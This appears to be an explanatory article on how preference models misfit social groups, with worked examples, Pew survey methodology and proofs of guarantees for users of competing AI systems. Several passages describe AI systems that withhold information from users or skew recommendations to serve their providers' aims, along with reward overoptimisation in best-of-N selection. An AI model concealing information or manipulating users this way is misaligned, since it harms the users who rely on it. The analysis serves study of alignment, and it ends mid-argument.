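# Worst-group approximation error in preference alignment across social groups

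## Preference models, social groups and the error between them

Preference alignment means training AI systems on records of what people prefer. A company shows people several responses from a language model (the kind of system behind a chatbot) and asks which they like best. It then fits a second model, called a preference model, to predict those choices, and trains the language model on the predictions. The company relies on predictions because it can't ask every future user about every future response, but the preference model predicts some people's preferences more accurately than others'.

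When a population is divided by one attribute, such as party or religion, the worst-group approximation error is the largest gap between any group's preferences and the best available model for that group. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proves guarantees for the users of competing AI systems, and these guarantees weaken as the error grows.

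### How comparisons train a language model

The usual method of preference alignment is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025) outlines the process in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They collect human comparisons between responses and use them to fit a reward model, a preference model that gives each response a single score. They then generate new responses, score them with the reward model and adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

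OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern for training preference models. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of four responses contains six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the 33,000 prompts in the reward model's training set yielded many times that number of comparisons.

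Turning comparisons into scores takes an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If response *i* has score $r_i$ and response *j* has score $r_j$, the chance that a person prefers *i* is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

With equal scores, the chance is 50 per cent. A lead of one point raises it to about 73 per cent, and a lead of two points to about 88 per cent. The predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so a single score has no meaning on its own. Adding ten to every score, for example, would leave the predictions unchanged.

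Training then adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. It is 0.31 if the preferred response scores one point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower.

In the last step, training maximises the language model's average score minus a penalty for drifting from its starting point. The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates what people prefer, and enough optimisation against it produces responses that score well but that people dislike. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, trains on the comparison pairs without a separate reward model, but it keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption. Preference training is now one stage alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.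 According to Lambert, it handles qualities that are hard to quantify, such as style and subtle preferences.

All of this leaves open whose preferences the scores reflect. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned InstructGPT to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and themselves. In a small test of how far those preferences carry over, they split the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4 per cent on the people in the training data and 69.6 per cent on the people left out. The drop is small, but all five groups came from one hired team, so the test provides little evidence about groups such as Democrats and Republicans.

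### Putting a group's preferences into numbers

To measure how far a model is from a group, researchers need to express the preferences of both in the same form. The simplest form is a distribution of answers to a survey question. If 60 per cent of a group choose the first of three options, 30 per cent the second and 10 per cent the third, the group's preferences on that question are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). A language model yields numbers of the same kind, because it assigns each option a probability of coming next in the text. A reward model yields only scores, so Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, scores the question with each option, exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula again.

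Survey answers are opinions about the world, though, not about chatbots. Someone who opposes limits on Chinese students in the US may not prefer a response that takes the same view. Ratings of AI responses are closer to what reward models train on. Elle also uses PRISM, a dataset of feedback from people who talked with language models. PRISM records nine attributes of each person, including religion but not party or income, which is one reason so much of the evidence on party and income groups comes from opinion surveys.

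In economic theory, a utility is a number for how good an outcome is for somebody. Collina and colleagues define a group's utility from an answer as the share of the group that chooses it, so the group above gets 0.6 from the first answer and 0.1 from the third. This is convenient because an error in predicting answers is then also an error in predicting utility. It is also crude, because an answer that a tenth of the group feels strongly about counts the same as one that a tenth chose with little conviction.

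### The American Trends Panel and OpinionQA

The survey answers in these studies come from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel* describes a standing panel of roughly 10,000 adults selected at random from across the country, so nobody can volunteer. The Center recruited panelists by random phone calls until 2018, and has since recruited them by post from a random sample of residential addresses. Each survey, or wave, often goes to only part of the panel, perhaps 5,000 people. Panelists update traits such as income once a year.

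Some people join and answer more readily than others, and Pew corrects for this by weighting respondents until the sample matches known facts about the population. For a wave in August 2026, Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) reports a cumulative response rate of 3 per cent, counting everyone who ignored the first letter or later dropped out. The benchmarks for that wave include religious affiliation, party affiliation and the 2024 presidential vote, but not income. Weighting can give Republicans their proper share of the sample, but the Republicans who joined may still think differently from those who didn't.

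In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built a dataset, OpinionQA, from 15 survey waves between 2017 and 2021 to compare language models with the public. It has 1,498 multiple-choice questions, on subjects from guns to automation, and covers 60 overlapping groups defined by 12 attributes. They calculate each group's answer distribution on a question by adding up the weights of the respondents who chose each answer, leaving out refusals. They found that the models of the day reflected some groups' opinions much better than others'.

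A partition is a division of people by one attribute. These are the OpinionQA partitions that bear on politics, religion and economic position:

| Partition | What respondents report | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Party | How they think of themselves in politics today | Republican, Democrat, Independent, something else |
| Ideology | How they describe their political views | Very conservative, conservative, moderate, liberal, very liberal |
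| Religion | Their present religion, if any | Protestant, Roman Catholic, Mormon, Orthodox, Jewish, Muslim, Buddhist, Hindu, atheist, agnostic, other, nothing in particular |
| Religious attendance | How often they attend services, apart from weddings and funerals | Six groups, from more than once a week to never |
| Income | Last year's family income before tax | Five brackets, with cut-offs at $30,000, $50,000, $75,000 and $100,000 |

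Group membership depends on what people report about themselves, so a voter who always backs the same party but calls herself an independent is grouped with the independents. The income brackets don't account for household size, so a single person and a family of six with the same $60,000 income fall into the same group. Every respondent belongs to several groups, one in each partition.

### Approximation error

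Suppose a model predicts (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) for the group whose answers are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The prediction is 0.10 too low on the first option, exact on the second and 0.10 too high on the third, so its largest error is 0.10. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the mean of the three squared errors.

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10^2 + 0^2 + 0.10^2}{3}} \approx 0.08$$

Over many questions, the largest error can be much larger than the RMSE. For example, a model might be exactly right on nine three-option questions and, on a tenth, 0.30 too low on one option and 0.30 too high on another. Its RMSE over the ten questions would again be about 0.08, but its largest error would be 0.30. Collina and colleagues prove theorems that need a bound on the largest error across all questions and answers, but they measure the RMSE because it is easier to compute. They state that a small RMSE is necessary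 but not sufficient for a small worst-case error.

So far this is the error of one particular model. Approximation error is what remains after choosing the best model from a given class:

$$\varepsilon_g = \min_{f \in F} \; \max_{q,\,a} \; \bigl| p_g(a \mid q) - f(a \mid q) \bigr|$$

Here $p_g(a \mid q)$ is the share of group *g* that would give answer *a* to question *q*, and *F* is the class of available models. *F* might contain every weighted combination of a dozen existing language models, or every reward model of the Bradley–Terry form. Replacing the maximum with a root mean square gives the RMSE version.

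More data does not remove this error. For example, a Bradley–Terry reward model gives each response a single score, so, as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes, it can express only transitive preferences: if A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C. Suppose a group has three equal parts. One part ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. Two thirds of the group then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No three scores can reproduce this cycle. The best fit gives all three responses the same score and so predicts a probability of 0.5 for each of these preferences. The true figure is 0.67, so the error is 0.17 however many comparisons are collected.

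### Sampling error and disagreement inside a group

$p_g$ can only be estimated from the answers of the group members who took the survey. Sampling error is the part of a measured gap that comes from asking too few people or too few questions. In Pew's August 2026 wave, the margin of error was 1.6 percentage points for the full sample of 5,166 and 7.5 points for the 252 respondents born in 2001 or later. The gap of 0.10 in the example above would exceed a margin of 7.5 points, but a gap of 0.05 would not.

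Estimates for small religious groups are noisier. The smallest OpinionQA wave has 2,524 respondents, so a group that makes up 2 per cent of them has about 50 members, and even a simple random sample of 50 has a margin of error of nearly 14 points. Squaring makes every random deviation positive, so this noise adds to the RMSE instead of cancelling out, and on average a small group looks harder to fit than it is.

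Disagreement within a group is separate from approximation error. Members of the group with answers (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) disagree with one another, but a model that predicts exactly those shares has no approximation error. It still can't reliably predict any one member's answer, since always guessing the first answer would be wrong 40 per cent of the time. The contractors who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time, so some of the reward model's wrong predictions reflect disagreement among people rather than a poor fit to the group as a whole. Because views vary within groups, Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, recommend using demographic labels to define and audit a reference population without assuming that a group has one canonical view.

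### The worst group in a partition

A partition's mean error is the average of its groups' errors, counting each group once, and its worst-group error is the largest of them. If five ideological groups have errors of 0.07, 0.08, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.09, the mean is 0.08 and the worst-group error is 0.09. Weighting groups by size would give an average closer to a typical person's experience, but a large error in a small group would then have little effect on it.

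Averaging over people can hide a model's errors on groups. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of a yes-or-no question and two groups of equal size. In one group 80 per cent say yes and in the other 20 per cent, but a model predicts the reverse. It correctly predicts 50 per cent for the whole population but is off by 60 percentage points for each group. The same can happen inside any group that contains smaller ones, such as moderates or Protestants. For a given question, splitting a group can raise a model's worst-group error but cannot lower it, because the error on the whole group is at most a weighted average of the errors on its parts. Finer partitions better reflect the errors individuals face, but they leave fewer respondents in each group, which increases sampling error.

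The error also depends on whether each group gets its own best fit or all groups share one model. A pooled model, trained on everyone's comparisons without group labels, can only fit a compromise where groups disagree, which adds a separate loss.

A low error means that a model fits the preferences a group's members state, even if those preferences are wrong. Santurkar and colleagues warn that a closer match to some groups could mean matching racist views, and they offer OpinionQA as a probe rather than a score to maximise. People also don't always state their real preferences. The panel has had trouble with social desirability bias, the tendency to give respectable answers to sensitive questions, and a model that fits the answers closely will also fit this bias.

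## Why the worst group limits a guarantee made to everyone

An error in predicting a group's preferences harms the group only when it leads a system to pick an answer the group likes less than another available one. How much the group can lose depends on the largest error.

### From prediction error to a bad choice

Suppose that every utility a model predicts for a group is within ε of the true figure. The group's true favourite is answer *a*, but the system picks answer *b* because *b* has the highest predicted utility. At worst, the model put *a* too low by ε and *b* too high by ε. With $u$ for true utility and $\hat u$ for predicted utility,

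$$u(a) \;\le\; \hat u(a) + \varepsilon \;\le\; \hat u(b) + \varepsilon \;\le\; u(b) + 2\varepsilon$$

so the choice costs the group at most 2ε. The result is standard and turns up well outside preference alignment. *Retain or Consolidate?* (2026), for instance, applies it to AI agents that have to choose how to compress their memories.

A group can lose as much as 2ε, where ε is the model's largest error, so no tighter bound holds in general. If the true utilities of two answers are 0.60 and 0.40 and the model predicts 0.50 for both, its largest error is 0.10, and the group loses 0.20 if the tie is broken the wrong way. Often the loss is smaller. If a group's utilities for three answers are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the model's largest error is again 0.10, the model must predict at least 0.5 for the first answer and at most 0.4 for the others, so the system picks the right one and the group loses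 nothing. A wrong choice is possible only when the group's favourite answer leads by 2ε or less.

Suppose four groups have largest errors of 0.04, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.10. Each group can lose at most twice its largest error, so the limits are 0.08, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.20. The lowest limit a company can promise to all four groups is therefore 0.20. A promise based on the mean error of 0.06 would set the limit at 0.12, but the fourth group could lose more than that.

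Better predictions for the other three groups would not improve this promise. If the company cut their errors to zero, the mean would fall to 0.025, but the promised error would still be 0.20. Halving the last group's error would lower the promised error to 0.10.

The argument assumes that the utility of each answer doesn't depend on the system's other answers, but for some preferences it does. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, give the example of someone who wants an automated system not to harm protected groups disproportionately. Whether one decision is acceptable to that person depends on all the others, so keeping the error on each answer small wouldn't ensure that the system satisfies the preference.

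### Competition for a single user

The 2ε argument also assumes that the system picks whatever it predicts the user will like best, but the company behind it may have other aims. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) asked whether competition between such companies could still serve a user well.

Their example is a doctor who consults AI systems sponsored by drug companies. Say that drug A is worth 0.6 to a patient and drug B 0.5. A's maker values the two prescriptions at 0.7 and 0.4, and B's maker at 0.5 and 0.6. Both have skewed preferences, but the skews cancel, and the average of the two is exactly (0.6, 0.5). The paper's central condition, market alignment, generalises this. Some weighted average of the providers' utilities $U_j$, plus a constant, must be within ε of the user's utility for every action *a* and every state of the world *y*:

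$$\max_{a,\,y} \; \Bigl| \sum_j w_j U_j(a,y) + c - u(a,y) \Bigr| \le \varepsilon$$

The weights can't be negative. In the version of the model with the fewest assumptions, each provider first commits to a system. The user tries them all, keeps the one that serves her best, and acts on its output. Providers care about her action even if she chose a rival's system, just as a drug company profits from a prescription no matter whose system recommended it. The paper studies the equilibria of this game, where no provider would gain by changing only its own system.

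In every equilibrium, the user gets at least what a perfectly aligned provider could have given her, minus 2ε. Suppose she got less. Any provider could then attract her by offering the system that a perfectly aligned provider would offer, and she would act the same way whichever provider offered it. In equilibrium, no provider gains by doing this, so no weighted average of their utilities rises either. But one such average tracks her utility to within ε, both before and after the switch, so the switch can't raise her utility by more than 2ε, which contradicts the supposition. The same bound holds for a user who consults every provider, as long as any one of them could tell her enough to find her best action.

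Collina and colleagues simulated small games with up to six providers. The user's utility never fell below the bound but equaled it in some games, so a value smaller than 2ε would not hold in every game. According to the abstract of the conference version of *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, competition does not always help when the condition fails.

The condition is also not enough without competition. The paper describes a judge who hears from a prosecutor and a defence attorney about a defendant who is guilty with probability two thirds. The judge gets a utility of 2 for a right verdict and 1 for a wrong one, and her utility is exactly the sum of the two lawyers' utilities. If each lawyer ignores the other, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence says "innocent" for every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones, so when the judge hears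 "innocent" the odds of guilt are even, and she is assumed to acquit. Her expected utility is 5/3, compared with 2 under full information.

A user can fare worse with a single provider. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) models a user who has to guess a list of yes-or-no facts and a provider that knows the facts but profits from every guess of "yes". If the facts are statistically independent, a system can be optimal for the provider and leave the user no better off than if she had guessed alone. However the facts are related, a system that is optimal for the provider can raise her score by at most half.

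Collina and colleagues offer one reason to expect market alignment to hold. If every provider tries to match the user's utility and misses at random, the errors average out. By their formula, about 600 independent providers are enough to keep the error to at most 0.10 with 95 per cent confidence, for 1,000 questions with four answers each. That is far more providers than any real market has. Averaging also removes only independent errors. If all providers misjudge a religious minority in the same direction, adding more of them won't help that minority. A well-chosen weighting can do much better than a simple average, so fewer than 600 providers may be enough, but the calculation is still a poor argument for expecting a good fit to every group.

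### Extending the model to many users

The single-user paper left open what happens when users want different things, which Collina and colleagues study in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*. Each user again picks one provider, talks to its system and acts. Her utility depends only on her own action and the state of the world, but a provider's utility can depend on everyone's actions.

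Whether a system is personalised or anonymous matters more than the size of the error. A personalised system, such as a chatbot with accounts and memory, can behave differently towards each user, and each user sees only the version meant for her. An anonymous system, such as a model that anyone can download and run, follows the same rules for everyone.

The guarantees compare each user's outcome with a benchmark: what she would get from a perfectly aligned provider that knew only what every relevant provider knows. If one provider knows a drug's price and side effects and another knows its side effects and effectiveness, the benchmark provider knows only the side effects. The proof needs this restriction because it relies on every one of those providers being able to offer the benchmark system.

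The conditions need to hold only for some subset of the providers, and the rest can have any aims. A larger subset makes it easier to match a user's preferences because there are more utilities to combine, but it can also shrink the information its members share. This lowers the benchmark, so a smaller error does not always mean a better guarantee.

Weak Market Alignment, the condition for personalised systems, has two parts:

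$$\Bigl| u^P_j - \Bigl(\sum_i \lambda_{j,i} F_{j,i} + c_j\Bigr) \Bigr| \le \varepsilon_P \qquad\qquad \Bigl| u_i - \Bigl(\sum_j w_{j,i} F_{j,i} + c_i\Bigr) \Bigr| \le \varepsilon_U$$

The left-hand part requires provider *j*'s utility $u^P_j$ to split into one piece for each user. $F_{j,i}$ measures how well user *i*'s action suits provider *j*, for example 1 if she buys the provider's product and 0 otherwise. The weight $\lambda_{j,i}$ is how much the provider cares about that user. The right-hand part requires user *i*'s utility $u_i$ to be close to a combination of the pieces that concern her, with weights $w_{j,i}$. No weight can be negative, and any provider whose piece is used in the combination must care about her at least a little. The error $\varepsilon_U$ is the approximation error of the group that the user represents.

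The guarantee relies on each provider's utility splitting into a separate contribution from each person. A company that earns money from every sale fits this condition. A company that wants a candidate to win an election may not, because the value of one more vote depends on how everyone else voted. That mismatch would make $\varepsilon_P$ large.

### The guarantee for personalised systems

Under Weak Market Alignment, Collina and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium of the personalised game, user *i* gets at least her benchmark utility minus

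$$2\varepsilon_U + 2\varepsilon_P\,\mu_i, \qquad \mu_i = \sum_{j:\,w_{j,i}>0} \frac{w_{j,i}}{\lambda_{j,i}}$$

The proof follows the single-user one, with some bookkeeping to keep the users apart.

1. Take any equilibrium and suppose that user *i* falls short of the benchmark by more than this amount.
2. Let one provider *j* from the subset change its system for user *i* alone, and offer her the benchmark system. She switches to it, or stays if she was already with that provider. No other user sees any difference, so no other user's action changes.
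3. Because this is an equilibrium, provider *j* does not gain. Split its utility into pieces, at a cost of up to $\varepsilon_P$ before the change and up to $\varepsilon_P$ after it. The other users' pieces are the same on both sides and cancel. What remains is that $\lambda_{j,i}F_{j,i}$ rises by at most $2\varepsilon_P$ on average, so $F_{j,i}$ rises by at most $2\varepsilon_P/\lambda_{j,i}$.
4. The same holds for every provider in the subset. Multiply each inequality by $w_{j,i}$ and add them up. The weighted sum of the pieces rises by at most $2\varepsilon_P\mu_i$.
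5. That weighted sum is within $\varepsilon_U$ of the user's utility, up to a constant that cancels. Swapping one for the other before and after the change costs $2\varepsilon_U$. The user therefore gains at most $2\varepsilon_U + 2\varepsilon_P\mu_i$ by moving to the benchmark system, which contradicts step 1.

Collina and colleagues state the condition with one $\varepsilon_U$ that has to cover all users, so the group with the largest error determines its value. In their discussion of survey data, they write that the errors of the hardest groups would dominate the bound. But the proof deals with one user at a time, and $\varepsilon_U$ enters only in step 5, where it measures the fit to user *i* alone. Each group can therefore have its own $\varepsilon_U$, and the worst group limits only the guarantee made to everyone. If providers' utilities split exactly, the four groups from the earlier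 example are guaranteed to fall no more than 0.08, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.20 below their respective benchmarks.

When $\varepsilon_P$ isn't zero, the group with the largest error may not have the weakest guarantee, because $\mu_i$ is large for users to whom providers give little weight. Suppose $\varepsilon_P$ is 0.01 and each user's utility draws equally on two providers. A group with an error of 0.10, to which both providers give a weight of 0.5, has a $\mu_i$ of 2 and can lose 0.24. A group with an error of 0.05 and weights of 0.25 and 0.05 has a $\mu_i$ of 12 and can lose 0.34.

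Collina and colleagues show that when someone with arbitrary preferences joins the market, existing users of personalised systems keep exactly the guarantees they had. They liken the effect of personalisation to a 1988 result by the economists Thisse and Vives, in which firms that can charge each customer a different price compete until prices fall to cost.

The guarantee rests on the strong assumptions that providers reach an equilibrium, which is hard to compute even in simpler games, and that users judge the systems correctly and draw the right conclusions from what they hear. In the single-user paper, Collina and colleagues call their own analysis "highly stylized". When a user stands for a whole group, with answer shares as utilities, the guarantee also covers only the group's average, so it does not extend to a Republican who disagrees with most Republicans.

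### Anonymous systems

Weak Market Alignment guarantees almost nothing when systems are anonymous, even if the errors are zero. Collina and colleagues prove this with a game between two providers and two users. Both providers know a number that the users don't, and each user can guess the number or play safe. For example, the number might lie between 1 and 200, with a right guess worth 1 and playing safe worth 0.01. A blind guess is then worth 0.005 on average, so an uninformed user plays safe.

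Provider 1 wants user 1 to guess a number correctly, but cares three times as much that user 2 plays safe. Provider 2 has the same preferences with the users swapped. If both providers say nothing, both users play safe and each provider gets 0.75. A provider that revealed the number would have to reveal it to both users, and would get only 0.25. Silence is therefore an equilibrium, and each user gets 0.01 instead of the 1 that an honest system would give. Personalisation would remove this equilibrium, because provider 1 could raise its own utility to 1 by telling only user 1.

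The theorem shows that such an equilibrium can exist, but not that markets will reach it. In the same game, both providers revealing the number is also an equilibrium, since neither can hide it while the other reveals it. But a guarantee has to cover every equilibrium, and here the approximation error does not help establish such a guarantee.

Collina and colleagues recover a guarantee with a stricter condition. Strong Market Alignment requires each provider's utility to be within ε of a weighted sum of the users' own utilities, again with no negative weights, and requires every user to have a positive weight from at least one provider. They also assume that each provider has some system that is best for all users at once. One that reveals everything the provider knows would qualify. User *i* then gets at least her benchmark utility minus

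$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{\lambda_i^*}, \qquad \lambda_i^* = \max_j \lambda_{j,i}$$

Suppose that, in equilibrium, user $i$'s utility is more than $2\varepsilon/\lambda_i^*$ below what she would get from the system that is best for everyone, where $\lambda_i^*$ is the largest weight any provider gives her. If the provider that gives her this weight switches to that system, her utility rises by more than $2\varepsilon/\lambda_i^*$ and nobody else's falls, so the provider's weighted sum of the users' utilities rises by more than $2\varepsilon$. This sum is within $\varepsilon$ of the provider's own utility both before and after the switch, so the provider also gains by switching, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

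The transfer factor is $1/\lambda_i^*$. If ε is 0.02, a group whose largest weight is 0.5 has a transfer factor of 2 and can lose at most 0.08. If its largest weight is 0.05, the factor is 20 and the bound is 0.80, which is nearly useless for utilities that run from 0 to 1. Large factors are plausible, since the worst group's factor was about 7 in the survey data that Collina and colleagues used, even with the best single model.

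The anonymous game has a different kind of worst group. In the personalised game, ε measures how badly a combination of providers fits the group. In the anonymous game, it measures how badly a combination of groups fits a provider, so it isn't a property of any one group. The transfer factor does differ between groups, and the guarantee is weakest for the group that even its most attentive provider cares little about. Predicting that group's answers perfectly would not improve the guarantee.

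Each group does still have a bound of its own, but the bounds are no longer independent. The proof works only because the switch harms nobody else. When no system is best for everyone, Collina and colleagues let a provider spend the first round of conversation asking users which group they belong to, and then give each group its best shared system for the remaining rounds. Users have no reason to lie, because their own group's version is the best they can get. The guarantee for user *i* then loses a further term (and the benchmark itself has one round fewer):

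$$\Delta \cdot \frac{\text{the provider's weights on all other users}}{\text{its weight on user } i}$$

Here Δ is the most any user could lose by getting this shorter, shared conversation instead of the provider's best full-length one. A single group with a lot to lose therefore raises Δ for everyone. If Δ is 0.01 and the provider gives 0.1 of its weight to one group and 0.9 to the rest, that group's extra loss is up to 0.09.

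Adding a user can do still more harm, even when the new user has the same preferences as the existing one. Suppose a provider serves one user, who gets 1 for correctly guessing which of two equally likely states holds and 2/3 for playing safe. The provider's utility is half of hers, so it reveals the state and she gets 1. Then a second user arrives with identical preferences, but the provider gains when this user plays safe. Because it benefits from keeping the second user ignorant, the provider now does best by revealing nothing, and the first user's payoff drops to 2/3.

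In anonymous systems, the worst group therefore limits more than the guarantee made to everyone. A group that providers would rather mislead or ignore can also weaken the guarantees made to all the other groups.

### Why an average error is not enough

A small RMSE can hide a large error on one question, so twice the RMSE is not an upper bound on what a group can lose on that question. Suppose a model predicts a group's answers exactly on 99 of a test's 100 four-option questions. On the last one, the group splits 85 to 15 between two options and the model predicts the reverse. The RMSE is only 0.05, but the system picks the less popular option and the group loses 0.70.

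An average error can support a weaker guarantee. If questions come up in practice in the same proportions as in the test, the average loss on four-option questions is at most about 2.8 times the RMSE, or 0.14 in this example. That may be good enough for small talk, but it is less reassuring if the one question with a large error is about abortion or end-of-life care.

Training and selection also favour responses that the reward model overrates, so a language model doesn't produce responses in the same proportions as a test set. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) studied generating many responses and returning the one with the highest score. As the number of responses grew, accuracy on a set of maths problems rose and then fell, although the scores of the chosen responses stayed high.

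They also proved a limit that applies to every method of selection. Let the reward model's RMSE, measured over the responses that the starting model usually produces, be $\varepsilon_{RM}$. No method can guarantee a loss below

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C}\;\varepsilon_{RM}$$

where *C* measures how rarely the starting model produces the responses one is hoping for. If the ideal response comes up once in 400 attempts, *C* is 400, and an RMSE of 0.05 can't rule out a loss of 0.25. This bears on social groups too. If responses that suit a small religious group are rarer in a model's output than responses that suit the majority, the same average error supports a weaker guarantee for the small group.

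Reward models are usually also reported with their accuracy, the share of comparisons they predict correctly, but accuracy can't replace the other figures. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that low error on pairs does not in general imply low squared error on scores, or the reverse. A model that multiplies every true score by a thousand ranks all pairs correctly but has an enormous squared error. If many responses are nearly equal in value, tiny errors in their scores can reverse a large share of the pairs while the squared error stays close to zero. The paper also proves that no bound on the loss based on average pairwise error holds for all problems, even if the bound includes a measure of coverage. Equal accuracy on Democrats' and Republicans' comparisons would therefore not show that both groups have the same protection.

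In the single-user paper, Collina and colleagues point out that the fit has to be good only on outcomes that could occur in equilibrium or under the best system for the user, so the largest error over every conceivable answer is a stricter measure than the proofs need. They could list these outcomes in their simulated games and compute the error on them alone. Nobody has such a list for real language models and social groups, and the largest error on a survey covers only the questions the pollsters asked.

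## What a single reward model loses when groups disagree

Developers usually train one reward model on pooled data, without group labels. Such a model misrepresents the preferences of every group that differs from the average, even if each group would be easy to fit on its own.

### The arithmetic of pooling

Suppose that 70 per cent of people belong to a group that answers yes to a question with probability 0.8, and the other 30 per cent to a group that answers yes with probability 0.3. The overall share of yes answers is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65. If a pooled model predicts yes with probability *q*, its average training loss is

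$$-0.65 \log q - 0.35 \log (1-q)$$

which is smallest at *q* = 0.65. The prediction is 0.15 too low for the majority and 0.35 too high for the minority. Another million answers would only bring the model closer to 0.65. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove the general version: the usual loss leads a pooled model to the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the data.

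For two groups with yes probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, where group 1 has share η, the pooled prediction is $\bar p = \eta p_1 + (1-\eta) p_2$. Subtracting it from $p_1$ gives

$$|p_1 - \bar p| = (1-\eta)\,|p_1 - p_2|$$

A group's error is therefore the gap between the groups times the share of people outside the group. The gap in the example is 0.5, so the error is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 for the larger group and 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 for the smaller one.

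Under pooled training, the smaller of two groups always has the larger error. For any prediction between $p_1$ and $p_2$, the two errors add up to the gap, so reducing one group's error raises the other's by the same amount. The lowest worst-group error a single prediction can reach here is 0.25, at a prediction of 0.55. Pooled training would produce this prediction only if each group supplied half the answers.

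The rule uses each group's share of the training data, which may differ from its share of users. If the minority makes up 30 per cent of users but only 10 per cent of annotators, the pooled prediction rises to 0.75 and the minority's error to 0.45.

With more than two groups, the rule still holds if $p_2$ is the average for everyone outside the group, but the smallest group is no longer always the worst off. For example, if three groups with shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent answer yes with probabilities 0.9, 0.2 and 0.6, the pooled prediction is 0.63 and the errors are 0.27, 0.43 and 0.03. The smallest group has the smallest error because its views are close to the average.

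### The impossibility theorem

Chakraborty and colleagues extend this argument from single predictions to the trained language model. They measure the diversity between two groups by the total variation distance between their preferences, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all outcomes. For a yes-or-no question, this is the absolute difference between the two groups' probabilities of answering yes.

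They assume that a reward is a weighted sum of numerical features of the prompt and the response. Each group's preferences then correspond to a list of weights $\phi_u$, and the pooled preferences to a list $\phi^*$. Their Lemma 1 gives a lower bound on the distance between the two lists:

$$\|\phi^* - \phi_u\| \;\ge\; \frac{\varepsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}, \qquad \varepsilon = \mathrm{TV}(p_u, p_j) - \max_{k \ne u} \mathrm{TV}(p_k, p_j)$$

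Here $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the feedback and *D* is an upper limit on the size of the features. The quantity ε measures how distinctive group *u* is by comparing the distance from *u* to some other group *j* with the distance from *j* to the next farthest group. It is not the approximation error of earlier sections.

The proof uses the triangle inequality to show that the distance from group *u*'s preferences to the pooled preferences is at least the distance from *u* to *j* minus the distance from *j* to the pool. Because the pool is an average of the groups weighted by their shares, its distance from *j* is at most the same weighted average of the groups' distances from *j*. Replacing the distances of all groups other than *u* with the largest of them leaves ε(1 − $\eta_u$). Finally, a small change in the weights can change preference probabilities by only a limited amount, so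 a gap in probabilities implies a gap in weights.

With only two groups, ε is the whole gap between them, and ε(1 − $\eta_u$) is exactly the error in the two-group rule.

Theorem 1 concerns the alignment gap. Take the language model that would be best for group *u*, judged by the group's own reward minus the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. The alignment gap is how much worse the model trained on the pooled reward does by the same measure. The published bound is

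$$\text{gap}_u \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda}{64\,\beta^2 L} \cdot \frac{\varepsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{D^2}$$

where β is the weight of the penalty, λ measures how well the data cover the different features, and *L* is one divided by the smallest probability that the language model gives to any response. The bound grows as a group becomes more distinctive or supplies less of the feedback. It also grows as the penalty gets weaker, since a language model then follows the reward more closely, mistakes included.

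### Which groups the theorem leaves out

The bound is useful only if ε is positive, which requires group *u* to be strictly farther from some group *j* than every other group is. In the example with yes probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.6, the group at 0.9 has an ε of 0.3 and the group at 0.2 has an ε of 0.4. The group at 0.6 is never the farthest from any other group, so its ε is negative for every *j* and the theorem gives it no useful bound.

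That omission is harmless when the group's error is only 0.03, but a group that fails the condition can also have a large error. Suppose that 90 per cent of people answer yes with probability 0.9, and two groups of 5 per cent each answer yes with probabilities 0.25 and 0.20. The pooled prediction is about 0.83. The group at 0.25 has an error of 0.58 but no bound, because the group at 0.20 is slightly more extreme. The group at 0.20 has a bound, but the other group is so close that ε is only 0.05, so Lemma 1 guarantees an error of about 0.05 when the true error is 0.63. If both small groups were at 0.20, neither would have a bound, although merging them into one group would restore it.

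Real partitions often look like this. On any question where the groups' answers run in order from very conservative to very liberal, the theorem can cover only the most conservative and most liberal of Pew's five ideological groups. Chakraborty and colleagues assume that one group is uniquely the farthest from the others, and they call it the minority regardless of its size.

The restriction comes from the proof's last simplification. The line before it holds in general:

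$$\mathrm{TV}(p_u, \bar p) \;\ge\; \mathrm{TV}(p_u, p_j) - \sum_k \eta_k\, \mathrm{TV}(p_k, p_j)$$

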